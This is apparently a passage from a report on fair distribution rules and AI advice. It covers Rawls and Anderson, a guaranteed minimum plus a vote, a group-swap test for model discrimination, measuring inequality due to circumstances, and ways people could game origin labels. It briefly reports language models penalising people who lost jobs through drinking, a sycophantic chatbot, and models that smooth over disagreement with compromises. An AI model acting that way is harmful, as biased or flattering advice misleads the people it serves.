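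| A stated principle in place of learned approval | People can read it and argue about it | Whoever writes it takes sides between contested theories |
| A choice behind a veil of ignorance | People can't pick a rule to suit their own position | The result may depend on the menu and the wording |
| Protections for minorities | Limits what a hostile majority can take | Someone has to decide which interests to protect |
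| Deliberation before a vote | Can bring out factual errors and inconsistencies | It is slow, and whoever briefs the voters can steer them |

Principles differ in how much information a system needs to apply them. Rawls argues that the difference principle is comparatively easy to apply, because it only requires identifying the people with the least and working out what would help them. Paying people by the task requires a count of tasks. "Give people what they earned" requires a history of each person's training, opportunities and luck, so the principle alone leaves most of the decision open. Weidinger and colleagues note that the public can evaluate a principle more easily than a large set of individual choices. This advantage is greatest when the principle is specific enough that everyone who applies it gets the same answer.

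Anderson's theory suggests a practical way to protect a minority. Suppose a fund has 10,000 dollars for ten people after a flood. It could first set aside 600 dollars per person for shelter and medical care, regardless of who had ignored the warnings, and let a vote decide how to divide the remaining 4,000. The guaranteed share would also protect people whom the system itself would penalize for their conduct. In the fundraising test described earlier, language models gave less money to people who had lost a job through drinking.

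A floor does not prevent discrimination in how the rest is divided. To detect it, Neuman proposes changing the groups that people belong to while keeping their material circumstances the same, and checking whether the decision changes. Using invented groups as well would show whether a model was relying on associations with familiar ones. The method would detect a direct response to race but could miss a response to a job or neighbourhood closely linked to it.

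Minority protections also need a definition of what they protect, because the rich are a minority too. In the online redistribution game, the players who started with the most opposed the AI's rule most often. If every outvoted group could block a change, the starting inequality would remain.

There is less evidence on deliberation. Neuman suggests that language models could help by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and pointing out inconsistent judgments. They could ask a voter, for instance, why quick eyes deserve a reward and a lucky ticket doesn't. But Neuman warns that a model trained to be inoffensive may recommend a compromise that hides a disagreement. A model like the more sycophantic chatbot described earlier might do little to bring voters closer together.

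The most defensible arrangement would probably combine a guaranteed minimum, which would come first, with a vote on a separate rule for each origin of inequality. Ideally, people would vote before they knew their own positions, and someone other than the voters would establish which origin applied in each case. Neuman would keep AI in an advisory role throughout, arguing that a model can't make a distribution legitimate by recommending it.

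### Who would certify the origin?

Economists already estimate how much of a country's inequality comes from circumstances, but their method can't determine this for an individual. In the method Grimalda and colleagues describe, researchers group people by circumstances they didn't choose, such as gender, country of birth and their parents' education. They then replace each person's income with the group's average and calculate the Gini coefficient of the result. Suppose one group has incomes of $20,000 and $60,000 and another has $20,000 and $100,000. The group averages are $40,000 and $60,000, which give a Gini of 0.10, while the actual incomes have a Gini of 0.35. Circumstances therefore account for 29 percent of the inequality in this example. The OECD average is almost 30 percent, and countries range from about 10 to 40 percent.

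Some of the remaining 71 percent is unearned. The person with $100,000 may have worked hard, been born with a rare talent or won a lottery, and the calculation treats all three alike. It also counts any difference in average effort between the groups as circumstance, though many of the spectators who judged discouraged workers would not have done so.

In individual cases, the people who know most about the origin of an inequality often have a stake in how it is explained. An employer can describe a favourite's promotion as a reward for performance. Winners tend to give themselves too much credit, and losers have a reason to blame luck. An independent auditor would have less to gain, but would need access to people's work records, family backgrounds and perhaps their health. The auditor would also end up making the official judgments of personal worth that Anderson objects to.

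The evidence on what people accept suggests several ways to game the label:

- **Hold a token contest.** Spectators accept large prizes for very narrow wins, so an organiser who wants to favour someone could set a short test that the person is likely to pass.
- **Hide the advantages.** A contest looks fairer if nobody records that one side had better training or more chances to score.
- **Pass the money through someone who worked for it.** People accept unequal gifts between friends almost as readily as unequal pay.
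- **Exaggerate effort.** In an American experiment that Grimalda and colleagues review, people transferred about 4 percentage points less of an entrepreneur's money to low earners who worked under six hours a day.

Penalties can discourage false claims, but they may have to be large. If a lottery winner gets 3 dollars and a performance winner gets 4, a lottery winner who falsely claims to have won on performance gains 1 dollar. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught and losing that dollar, the fine must exceed 9 dollars before lying loses money on average. A fine that size would also hurt honest people whose records were wrong, so they would need a way to appeal.

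A recorded origin doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier pooled example with half the gaps due to lotteries, a rule that used the origin agreed with 75 percent of votes, and an equal split in every case with 55 percent. If each label is correct with probability *a*, the rule that uses the origin agrees with a share of

0.75*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.5*a*

which is better than always splitting equally if *a* is above 0.6. Cheating mostly goes one way, because lottery winners gain from a performance label. If a share *g* of them get one, agreement is 0.75 − 0.3*g*, and the rule stays ahead until two-thirds of lottery winners cheat. By then, though, two-thirds of the people who lost a lottery would be getting 2 dollars instead of the 3 that most voters wanted them to have.
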